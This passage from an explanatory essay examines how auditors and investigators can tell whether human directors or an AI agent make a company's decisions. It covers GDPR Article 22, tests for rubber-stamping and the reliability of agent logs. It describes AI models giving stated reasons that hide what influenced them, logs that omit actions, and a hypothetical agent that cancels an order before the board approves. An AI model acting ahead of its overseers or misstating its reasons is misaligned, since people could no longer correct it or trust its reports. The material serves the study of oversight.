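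The reply about shares has the same limit. It supports using the beneficial ownership rules to find a company's owner, but the owner and the effective manager are often different people. In the Cavendish case, a search for the beneficial owner would probably have led to the offshore entrepreneur and missed the man who decided which creditors to pay.

### When a machine's score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the only one of these tests designed with machines in mind. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it, and they come with safeguards such as a right to have a human step in.

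A company could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine produced. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

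The court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effect on the applicant was significant because, according to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Since the score played a "determining role", the court treated producing it as a decision in itself.

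The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain it, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

This is very close to asking when a decision is settled. The bank still sent the refusal, and an employee may well have looked at the file first. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as covering cases in which people took part but nearly always followed the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the result depends on a factual finding about how the bank behaved. Courts also decide residence on findings of fact about behavior.

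But following a score almost every time is weaker evidence than the judgment makes it look. If the scores are accurate, careful bankers will refuse most applicants with poor ones, just as careful directors will accept most proposals from a good AI. The finding also covered only refusals, and a bank that turned down nearly everyone with a poor score might still have thought hard about applicants with a decent one. Anyone trying to show that a board has stopped deciding needs to distinguish careful agreement from blind agreement. The court didn't need to, because it was deciding whether the applicant had rights against SCHUFA.

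Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's regulator similarly expects reviewers to weigh a recommendation rather than apply it routinely. These criteria are stricter than the test for directors in *Wood v Holden*. A director who reads one persuasive page from an AI and signs it has made a decision for tax purposes, but signing off a loan application in the same way, without opening the applicant's file, might not count as meaningful human involvement.

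After SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled in February 2025 in favour of a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract following an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote the regulators' phrase into law, defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". It also lifted most of the general ban on such decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as well, so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

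In a company run by an AI, Article 22 would mostly apply to decisions about staff and customers. Suppose the importer's agent ranks the warehouse workers every month and a manager almost always dismisses whoever comes last. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking counts as the decision. Luna's firing of the clerk in San Francisco would probably fall outside the rule even if the shop were in Europe, because people at Andon Labs were closely involved.

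Article 22 doesn't cover a decision to close a warehouse, because choosing which building to give up, unlike choosing which workers to lay off, doesn't involve evaluating individuals. An agent could therefore borrow money, drop a product line and pick the next chief executive's strategy without making any decision that Article 22 covers.

| Test | What it asks | Whom or what it can name | What it proves |
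|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow director | Do the directors habitually follow an outsider's directions? | A human being or a company | Real influence over the board, which may still be deciding for itself |
| De facto director | Who does a director's work without a valid appointment? | A human being or a company | That this person took part in governing the company |
| Beneficial ownership | Who ultimately owns or controls the company? | A human being | Often only ownership |
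| Article 22 of the GDPR | Did an automated process in effect make a significant decision about an individual? | An automated process and the organisation responsible for it | That a machine made that decision, with nothing about strategy |

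## Measuring whether human directors really decide

Judges usually reconstruct what a board did years afterwards, from old emails and the directors' memories. An auditor who visits a company today can watch its directors review an AI agent's proposals and measure how they do it. "The board decides" is too vague to measure, but it implies four conditions that an outsider can observe:

1. The directors have the information they need.
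2. They have time to use it.
3. They can refuse without the business stopping.
4. They sometimes change the outcome.

The auditor should also ask who chose the options the directors considered, because a board can meet all four conditions even when the agent wrote every option.

Together these tests are stricter than the legal minimum for a decision, so a board that fails one may still be legally in charge. They are closer to what data protection regulators expect of people who review automated decisions. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, adds that reviewers should understand the system's limits and step in before the decision takes effect.

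### Signs of a real review

The auditor compares the information that reached the directors with what the agent had, and looks for anything that came from another source. A board that knows the furniture importer's northern warehouse only through the agent's paper can notice that two figures disagree, but not that both are wrong. The auditor can also ask each director, without notes, what the company agreed to, what it would cost and what could go wrong. Trapman, who signed what arrived by fax for Laerstate, often couldn't have answered. Questions that directors asked at the time are better evidence, because nobody can prepare them afterwards. But a count of questions is easy to inflate, so the auditor should note whether an answer could have changed the decision. Learning what happens to Scottish deliveries once the warehouse closes could have changed it, but not learning whether the resolution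 needs a witness.

Board software can show when a paper arrived and when a director approved it. A 60-page paper holds perhaps 24,000 words, or about 100 minutes of reading, so a director who approved it four minutes after it arrived can't have read it all first. A long gap is much weaker evidence that she did read it, since she may not have been reading during that time. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, gives no ideal review time because it depends on the context, but suggests rehearsing the process with reviewers to learn how long it takes. An auditor could similarly time an experienced outsider doing a proper review of the board's paper.

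Directors may have the formal power to refuse an agent's plan but be unable to use it in practice. If the agent holds the supplier contacts, the stock records and the only working forecast, turning down its plan could leave the importer without one. The auditor can ask the company to run for a day with the agent switched off, or look at what happened after the last refusal. If the agent kept sending back a slightly reworded proposal until the directors signed, the refusal had little effect. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, includes "stop-the-line" authority in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). This authority lets a reviewer halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

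That fear can be enough to stop people from refusing. Staff at Polish job centres could correct an algorithm's profiles of unemployed people, but the system recorded every correction and a trainer warned that the ministry would check them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reports that the staff rarely went against the algorithm. A director who expects to lose her seat for disagreeing with the software the owner prefers is in a similar position. Refusing can be expensive for any board, for instance when a bank is about to call in a loan, so it is useful to compare how hard it is to refuse the AI system's proposal with how hard it would be to refuse the same proposal from a human chief executive.

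The override rate is the share of an AI system's proposals that human reviewers reject or materially change. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, tells organisations to log each override with the reasons for it. The auditor should compare the system's first draft with what the company finally did, and count changes of substance, such as to the price, site or conditions, but not changes of wording. Using the system's final draft instead would miss the changes directors made while the system was preparing it.

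Even a carefully counted override rate is ambiguous. It may fall because the directors have stopped looking, or because the agent has learned what they will accept, in which case they are shaping its proposals without rejecting any. A high rate may only mean that the agent makes bad proposals. The European Data Protection Supervisor thinks a system that needs frequent human correction shouldn't be used until it is fixed.

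### Who wrote the menu

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers that used software to score job applicants. The evidence suggested that managers concentrated on high scorers and hardly looked at the rest, although most of the employers believed that their managers made the decisions and the software only helped. The managers were making real choices only among the applicants the software had scored highest. The ICO treated the rejections of low scorers as automated decisions, even where a manager had clicked the button.

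A board can do well on review time, questions and edits while choosing only among options the agent selected. For example, it might spend an afternoon debating the agent's three preferred sites for a new warehouse without knowing about the other nine. The auditor therefore needs to count how many of the options came from a person, check whether anyone analysed them as thoroughly as the agent's own, and see whether the company ever adopted one. Having the directors list the options they would consider before they see the agent's paper would reveal even more.

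AI can also give a board more options to consider. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) reports that researchers brought AI into executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian company, and found that it led executives to consider alternatives they might otherwise have missed and slowed them down enough to reflect. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director at a company that makes frequent acquisitions who asks an AI to argue against every deal. If an option came from an AI because a director went looking for objections, that is a sign that the board is doing its job.

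### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose the importer's agent sends the board 100 proposals and the directors approve every one. This is only weak evidence that they are rubber-stamping, which can be illustrated with made-up figures, since nobody has measured the real ones on a board. Assume that 1% of the agent's proposals are bad. Directors who really review proposals catch 60% of the bad ones, while directors who rubber-stamp catch 5%, perhaps because a few mistakes appear on the page they sign. Neither group ever rejects a good proposal.

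Real reviewers then reject 0.6% of all proposals, which is 60% of 1%. Their chance of approving 100 in a row is 0.994^100, or about 55%. Rubber-stampers reject 0.05%, so their chance is 0.9995^100, or about 95%. An unbroken run is likely from either board, and only about 1.7 times as likely from rubber-stampers. An auditor who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of rubber-stamping at 63%.

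If the auditor plants five flawed proposals, rubber-stampers would approve all five with a probability of 0.95^5, or 77%, and real reviewers with a probability of 0.4^5, or 1%. Five approvals would therefore favor rubber-stamping by about 76 to 1, and the auditor should be almost 99% sure of it. Only 1 in 100 ordinary proposals has a flaw to catch, so the auditor would need to see about 780 ordinary approvals in a row to get evidence this strong, which would take 26 years at 30 proposals a year.

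| What the auditor sees | Chance with real review | Chance with rubber-stamping | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary approvals in a row | 55% | 95% | Rubber-stamping, 1.7 to 1 |
| No planted flaw caught out of five | 1% | 77% | Rubber-stamping, 76 to 1 |
| One caught | 8% | 20% | Rubber-stamping, 2.7 to 1 |
| Two caught | 23% | 2% | Real review, 11 to 1 |

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Directors often turn down good proposals because they dislike the risk or prefer something else. If real reviewers also sent back 2% of the good proposals, 100 straight approvals would favour rubber-stamping by 13 to 1, so unbroken approval is more suspicious on a board that used to be argumentative. The planted flaws might also be so subtle that real reviewers would catch only 20% of them, in which case missing all five favours rubber-stamping by just 2.4 to 1. An auditor should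 therefore test the flaws on experienced outsiders first, to learn how many a careful reader finds.

The calculation also assumes that the five tests are independent. If all five are versions of the same accounting trick, sent in a week when the finance director is ill, they provide closer to one test's worth of evidence.

### Planting a flawed proposal

Regulators already recommend tests like this for staff who review automated decisions. The EDPS suggests regularly injecting anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly people respond. The ICO and the Dutch Data Protection Authority call the practice "mystery shopping".

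A flaw planted to test a board has to concern the merits of the proposal. The Jersey directors in *Development Securities* might well have caught a wrong date. A better test is a proposal to close a warehouse that would save £200,000 a year in rent but, according to a table on page nine, add £500,000 a year in delivery costs. Any director who considers whether the company should close the warehouse will have enough information to see that it would lose money by doing so.

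A proposal planted to test the directors must never take effect. Somebody outside the board, such as the auditor, should keep a sealed list of these proposals and stop any that the directors approve before the agent acts on them, for example by giving notice to a landlord. Some proposals are unsuitable however careful the auditor is, such as a fake takeover at a listed company, which could leak and move the share price.

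Directors owe the company legal duties, and tricking them without warning into approving a harmful plan would be unfair and might ruin their trust in genuine papers. The auditor can instead ask the board to agree that some proposals over the next year will be tests, without revealing which. Directors who know they may be tested will probably read more carefully, so a board that catches every flaw has shown that it can review proposals, but not that it normally does. If it misses every flaw despite the warning, it has very little excuse. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly.

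Testing directors frequently with planted mistakes makes their detection rate more misleading. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that results from planted defects can overstate how many real ones people detect, and cites a finding that people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. If one proposal in ten is a test, the directors are looking for something common, whereas the agent's real mistakes may occur once a year.

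A company can test its directors without deceiving them with false documents. It can give them the agent's facts but not its recommendation, let them reach a view, and then compare that view with the recommendation. The EDPS and the Dutch Data Protection Authority both suggest having people regularly decide without the system. This test shows whether the directors can form their own view, but not whether they would keep it after learning that the agent disagreed.

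### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

Experiments have measured catch rates in settings other than boards, and many of those rates are closer to the hypothetical 5% than to the hypothetical 60%.

In *Tri-System Theory of Cognition*, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of them, 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one, confidently explained, on others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right where its answer was correct, but 31.5% where its answer was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage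 points.

About half of the advice was wrong, so these people overrode the chatbot roughly 14% of the time overall. An auditor who found that rate on a company's board would probably take it for healthy scepticism, yet these people had accepted four out of five wrong answers. This is a good reason not to treat every board above some minimum override rate as being in control.

Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments, bringing the total to 1,372 people. In one, they paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that this made people far more likely to override wrong advice, although *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint of the same research, states that it didn't remove the effect. Boards are paid, but they rarely get quick feedback. The importer may wait two years to learn whether closing the warehouse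 was a mistake, and will never know what would have happened otherwise.

A separate study used a model that was usually wrong on the questions it answered. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, accuracy fell from 27% without the AI to 9% with it, and the share of people willing to admit that they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people for accuracy raised the figures with the AI only to 16% and 8%. An auditor could look for similar admissions in a board's minutes, since a director saying "I don't understand this well enough to vote" is strong evidence that a person is still thinking about the decision.

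Experts are also misled by wrong AI suggestions, though less often than novices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in hospitals. But the experiment resembles the situation of a board whose new AI agent does well in its first few meetings.

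Other studies of professionals are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal requirements with an AI's help. They caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. This is evidence that the doctors didn't simply copy the AI, though similar notes can't show how carefully they thought.

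### Ninety-seven per cent approval

The largest set of published approval data comes from programmers. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before taking actions such as running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure has the same weakness as the importer's 100 approvals.

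In a test Anthropic ran, an outside vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the command did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. They were working in a test environment and not on their own code, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had an interest in human reviewers doing badly, because it published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

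The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The difference between 3% and 39% is probably more informative about boards than either figure alone. People who click through dozens of small requests will still argue about what the agent should do next, and a board's decisions are much more like plans. But rejecting a plan in Claude Code takes a few seconds and the agent quickly writes another, whereas rejecting a financing plan the day before a loan falls due may leave the company no time to prepare an alternative.

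An approval rate also leaves out everything the agent does without asking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. A board could do the equivalent by passing a resolution that raises the agent's spending limit from £50,000 to £5 million. The directors would then decide far less, though they might override a larger share of the proposals that still reached them.

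### From puzzles and mammograms to boardrooms

None of these experiments tested a board. Directors make few decisions, receive papers in advance, sit with colleagues who may notice what they miss, and can be sued. These conditions should make them more careful than a student solving a puzzle or a programmer answering a fiftieth permission request. The steep decline over a long session may hardly apply to a board that votes on five things every two months.

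Other differences could make directors more likely to defer to an AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check independently, and that non-specialists accept more wrong answers. A strategy paper is much harder to check than a mammogram, and many directors are part-timers from other industries. Working as a group helps only if the members think independently, and Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink in boardrooms. The experiments therefore justify testing a board that relies on an AI agent, but they can't be used to predict how often it would catch errors.

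Surveys show that many directors now use AI, mostly for reading and preparation. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a 2026 survey of 104 directors of American public companies, in which 82% had used generative AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025. About 30% had used it to summarise board papers, and 54% said their company had no guidance on directors' use of it. The publication ran the survey with the research arm of Diligent, which sells board software. OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, puts use among directors at 92%.

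The Norwegian business school NHH has less commercial interest in the findings than a vendor would. Its *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (2026) reports a survey from January and February 2026, in which 75% of respondents used AI in some form for board work, though many only occasionally. According to the NHH summary, 40% used it to read ahead or summarise board materials, and analytical uses were less common.

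Summarising affects whether directors have the information they need. If the importer's agent writes a 60-page paper and a director reads another AI's one-page summary of it, two AI systems have determined what information reaches her, and the review time recorded in the board software will look reasonable for one page.

*How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), a Deloitte survey of 92 public and 14 private companies, found that most respondents were unsure whether their directors used AI tools at all. Only 8% had rules expecting directors to review or check what the AI produced. The company secretary may therefore not know how the board uses AI, so an auditor should ask each director privately. Surveys like this measure how many directors use AI, but not how many would notice if it were wrong.

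### When it is sensible to agree

A director who always follows a good adviser may be behaving rationally. If the agent is right 99 times in 100 and the director alone would be right 80 times, overruling the agent will usually make the company worse off. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system "may be adaptive or even optimal". The study with the usually wrong model partly addresses this objection, since deferring to that model was a mistake. But people used to better chatbots could reasonably have expected a better model.

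Directors who defer to an AI may still be in control if their agreement depends on what it proposes. A board that approves 100 good proposals but refuses a bad one planted as a test is following a good adviser. If it approves the planted proposal and four more like it, it would apparently have approved anything, so its earlier approvals aren't evidence that it thought those proposals were good.

If directors deliberately stop checking the agent's decisions because they think it is so reliable that checking wastes their time, the agent is the company's effective manager, just as it would be if the board had formally handed over strategy and stopped meeting. This could still be a wise way to run the company.

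The directors would also need good evidence that the agent is this reliable. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb for how many clean audits a kind of task needs before it can go unreviewed, which is roughly three divided by the highest error rate that would be acceptable without review. For an error rate of 1%, that means 300 audits. An agent that reorders stock could pass 300 audits in a month. The importer has two warehouses and might close one once in a decade, so its board will never have a comparable record for the decisions that determine who is managing the company.

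## The records that show who made a decision

An auditor who is present while a board works can test its directors, but most investigators arrive later and have to rely on records to establish who proposed a decision, who made it and who carried it out.

### Dropping a product line

Suppose the furniture importer stops selling garden furniture, which brings in a fifth of its revenue. An AI agent handles purchasing and drafts the board's papers. The decision leaves a trail:

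1. On Monday 2 March the agent compares the margins on every range and concludes that the company should drop garden furniture. Its log holds the analysis, and the history of its instructions shows what goal it had and who set it.
2. On Wednesday 4 March it emails a factory in Vietnam to cancel next season's order. The factory has its own copy of the email.
3. On Thursday 5 March it drafts a board paper and a resolution. The document system stores each version with a time and an author.
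4. On Tuesday 10 March two directors approve the resolution in the board software, which logs when each of them opened the paper and when they approved it. The company secretary files the minutes.
5. On Friday 13 March the company pays the factory a cancellation fee of £180,000. The bank records the payment and whose credentials authorised it.

According to the minutes, the board decided on 10 March, but the agent had cancelled the order six days earlier, before the board paper existed. Unless the directors had agreed to the plan in some other way, this is strong evidence that the agent made the decision. The investigator should still ask the factory whether it would have reinstated the order on 10 March. If so, the directors could have reversed the cancellation that day, and it matters whether they considered doing so.

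To find out who proposed a decision, an investigator starts with the earliest record of the idea, which may not be the agent's analysis. For example, a sales manager might have asked the agent in February to "take a hard look" at garden furniture. Whoever carried out the decision is easier to find, because outsiders will also have records of a cancelled order or a fee payment, but a clerk who releases a payment may not know the reason for it. No single record identifies who made the final decision, so the investigator has to work that out from the order of events and what each person knew at the time.

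### Minutes, emails and bank files

Signed minutes are good evidence that a company adopted a resolution, but weak evidence of how it reached the decision. Lawyers and company secretaries often, and legitimately, draft minutes before a meeting to get the wording of the resolutions right. But a statement that the directors "carefully considered" a proposal is not evidence that they did if someone wrote it before they met. This is one reason the handwritten notes in *Development Securities* carried more weight than the formal minutes.

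Carey Olsen advises boards to record in their minutes how they reached a decision as well as what they decided. This is good advice for an honest board, but a language model can now write two pages of plausible boardroom discussion as easily as one line, so detailed minutes are weaker evidence than they used to be. An investigator should look for details that nobody could have written in advance, such as a question the finance director had to leave the room to find a figure for, and then check for the email in which she asked for it.

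Tribunals tend to trust correspondence more than minutes because people write most emails to get something done, without thinking about who might read them years later. They also tend to trust it more than memory. S&W report that the tribunal in *Cogefin* applied *Gestmin*, a 2013 High Court judgment that favours documents from the time over witnesses' recollections. Careful wording in minutes written afterwards can't change the order of events in those documents.

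A bank's correspondence shows who actually gave instructions on a company's account. These may not be the people named in the bank mandate, which sets out who is authorised to operate the account. In *Cogefin*, banks including Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs often took instructions directly from Giuseppe Ciardi, and the directors supplied signatures afterwards. Banks keep their own copies of such messages, so an investigator can check them without relying on the company's files.

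A company's internal list of who may sign what has the same limit as a mandate. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar point about the organisation charts that companies often offer as proof of human oversight of AI. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, the decisions that person could make, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved.

Drafts can show who narrowed the options. If an early version of the garden furniture paper offered the option of keeping a smaller range and the final version didn't, the version history should show whether a person or the agent deleted it. But the timestamps come from the company's own computers, and moving files to a new system can change them without anyone intending it. A copy attached to an email in an outsider's inbox gives a more reliable date.

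Events long before and after a decision can also help show who made it. Carey Olsen note that a court may examine plans that predate the company. For the importer, that would include how its founder set up the agent and what the founder expected the directors to do. If a director who approved the closure asked in April why the garden chairs had vanished from the website, it would be hard to believe that she had decided to remove them.

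Correspondence also has gaps. Two directors who share an office may settle a question in person and write nothing down, so an absence of emails doesn't prove that they left the decision to the agent.

### What the agent's own records prove

A person can influence an AI agent only through its inputs, so a complete log will contain anything the directors told it, unless somebody else passed the message on. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a design for such logs and stresses that they must preserve the order of events, including what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked and which person it consulted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log the plans an agent rejected. An investigator could then compare the options the agent considered with the ones it showed the board.

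Standing instructions are the lasting text that sets an agent's goals and limits. Their edit history is the best evidence that a person was working through the agent. If the contractor in Sydney added "phase out garden furniture" on 27 February, she proposed the closure and probably made the decision too. If the instructions have been only "maximise profit" since last summer, they don't show that anybody chose to drop garden furniture. The investigator would still have to check the messages people sent the agent, since a person can steer it that way without editing the instructions.

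Permissions determine which tools and accounts an agent can use. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that these settings don't show what the agent actually did. They can still help narrow down who made a decision. If the agent couldn't make a payment above £50,000 without approval, somebody either approved the cancellation fee or changed the limit.

Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, link an action to an account. If the importer lets its agent use a director's banking login, the bank will record the director as the payer, and it may be impossible to tell later which of them made the payment. Zhao gives the example of an email account that an agent may share with a person. The mail system shows that a message left the account, but not which of them sent it.

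An approval event records that a person allowed an action, and it matters which system wrote the record. In another of Zhao's examples, a firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after somebody clicks to confirm in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy requires a separate server to issue a permission that names the recipient and identifies the exact file, but the server has no such permission. The only record of approval therefore comes from the agent's own software. Zhao concludes that the email broke the policy, and cites a draft internet standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

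An approval also has to match what the agent then did. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved and executed actions among the threats to reliable evidence. For instance, a director who approved dropping garden chairs hasn't approved dropping the whole range. Even if the actions match, that doesn't show what the director understood when she approved the action.

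Payment systems are starting to produce better records of this kind. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user's signed authorisation is valid only for a particular transaction and the system returns a receipt. Visa has a protocol that lets merchants verify an agent. *Provable Authority* itself proposes checking an agent's authority against the same company record that governs human staff, with limits on each payment and on the total. These records could prove that the importer's agent was allowed to pay the £180,000, but they wouldn't show who chose to drop the range.

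None of these records shows whether a person would have stopped the agent. If a log contains no human intervention, the directors may have watched every step and agreed with it, or they may never have looked. Evidence that they stopped the agent in a similar case last year would help. If there is none, a planted proposal can test what they would do now.

### Why the agent's stated reasons may be wrong

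Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. A log may include this text, but like the minutes of a meeting, it can be an unreliable record of how the agent made its decision.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is accurate by adding a hint about the answer to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models that used a hint mentioned using it less than 20% of the time. That figure shouldn't be applied to every agent, because *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the accuracy of stated reasoning depends on the model and the task, and that models trained to reason do substantially better than others.

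*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) suggests that training is partly responsible for inaccurate explanations. Training rewards models for giving reasons that satisfy human evaluators, and those reasons may differ from what happened inside the model. The paper also describes evidence that models rely more on their written reasoning when a problem needs a lot of computation. An agent's long analysis of product margins may therefore be more trustworthy than its explanation of a quick answer.

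The hint experiments are especially relevant when looking for a person behind an agent, because an instruction from the contractor is a kind of hint. If she tells the agent to favour indoor furniture, its reasoning might mention only margins. An investigator therefore has to read everything the agent received and can't rely on the agent's account of what influenced it.

The investigator can also test the stated reason. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes changing the factor a model gave as decisive and checking whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implies. If the importer's agent gave low margins as its reason for dropping the garden furniture range, the investigator could double the margin on that range in a copy of the data and rerun the agent several times, because its answers may vary. If it keeps dropping the range, low margins probably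 weren't the real reason.

The test requires the same model, instructions and data, so it is important to record the model version. The test may become impossible once the provider retires the model. But false reasons do limited damage to an inquiry into *who* decided. If the log reliably shows that the agent picked garden furniture without being told to, the agent made that choice, whatever its reasons.

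### Checking a log against somebody else's

Most agent logs come from a single source, the harness, which is the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen harnesses and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

Such records can be wrong without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues ran one widely used harness exactly as its makers released it, and in 19 of 28 runs its records left out tool calls that the model had made. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

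Companies often describe their logs as tamper-proof, which usually means that the log has a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and it changes if the data changes. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who later edits an entry breaks the chain. But the chain can't detect an entry that was false or missing from the start. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write 28 false records, its hash chain verified all of them. Somebody who controls the entire log may also be able to rebuild the chain, so the authorisation system for agents described in *aiAuthZ* (2026) lets operators store the latest hash in an outside system that nobody can overwrite.

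Careful readers can still miss altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked people and AI models to spot the changes. Three people read each record, and a majority flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The best AI reader caught about half of the altered records. The AI readers also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words. An auditor who asks an AI to summarise an agent's logs is therefore likely to get a summary that relies too heavily on the agent's account.

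Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own ledger of the messages between the harness and the model and of the programs the harness started. In one set of runs, a mechanical comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger, which suggests that an auditor could also ask a provider for its copies, if the provider still has them. The tests used coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so the method may work less well for an agent that runs a business for months.

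Zhao gives a short proof that a company's own log can't be used to show that the log is complete. If the agent made a payment and the log omits it, the log looks the same as it would if the payment had never happened. The auditor therefore needs a record from somebody else, such as a bank, and should compare the two in both directions. Tracing entries from the log to the bank's record shows whether the logged payments happened, and tracing them from the bank's record to the log shows whether the log left any out.

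The importer already deals with many outsiders that keep such records, including its bank, the factory, the shipping company and its landlords. But these records cover only the company's external actions. The factory's records can prove when the order was cancelled, but not whether the directors ever considered keeping a smaller range. Independent evidence is therefore better for showing who carried out a decision than who made it.

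An auditor can partly make up for this by turning a vague claim, such as "Our board makes all the strategic decisions", into one that outside records can test. Following Zhao's method, the company would specify the rule, the period, the records and who writes them. It might claim that between January and June the directors approved every contract change worth more than £100,000 before the agent told the other party. The auditor would take the approvals from the board software and the notices from the suppliers.

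A single exception disproves such a claim, so the email of 4 March would be enough. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to show that the records cover every contract change. If the company had lost the board software's logs for March, Zhao would call the claim undecidable unless another case disproved it. The auditor should then report which record is missing rather than assume that the directors never approved anything.

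### Identifying the agent

A company may run dozens of agents, some of which create others to handle parts of a task. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses giving each agent an identifier, which could link the actions of these sub-agents to the agent that created them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes identity tokens that include the agent's model, provider and version. Reporters have disagreed about which model was running Andon Market, and such tokens on Luna's actions would identify it.

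Other proposals connect the agent to a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a scheme that lets an outsider verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what it may do. With this scheme, the Vietnamese factory could have checked whether the importer's agent had authority to cancel an order before accepting the cancellation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent permissions that expire automatically and can be ended early.

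*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that identifiers can be stolen. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a subtler problem in which someone uses misleading input to trick a properly authenticated agent into using its powers on the wrong target. The log would then show a valid action by an authorised agent.

An identifier that names an agent's owner doesn't show who makes the agent's decisions. If every credential at the importer lists the finance director as owner, her name will be attached to thousands of actions she has never heard of. An investigator should give her name in those records no more weight than the signature of a nominal director.

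| Record | What it shows | Main weakness | What corroborates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | The board adopted a resolution | Somebody may have written them before the meeting | Handwritten notes, emails from the same week |
| Emails and messages | Who asked, who answered and in what order | They miss conversations | The other party's copy |
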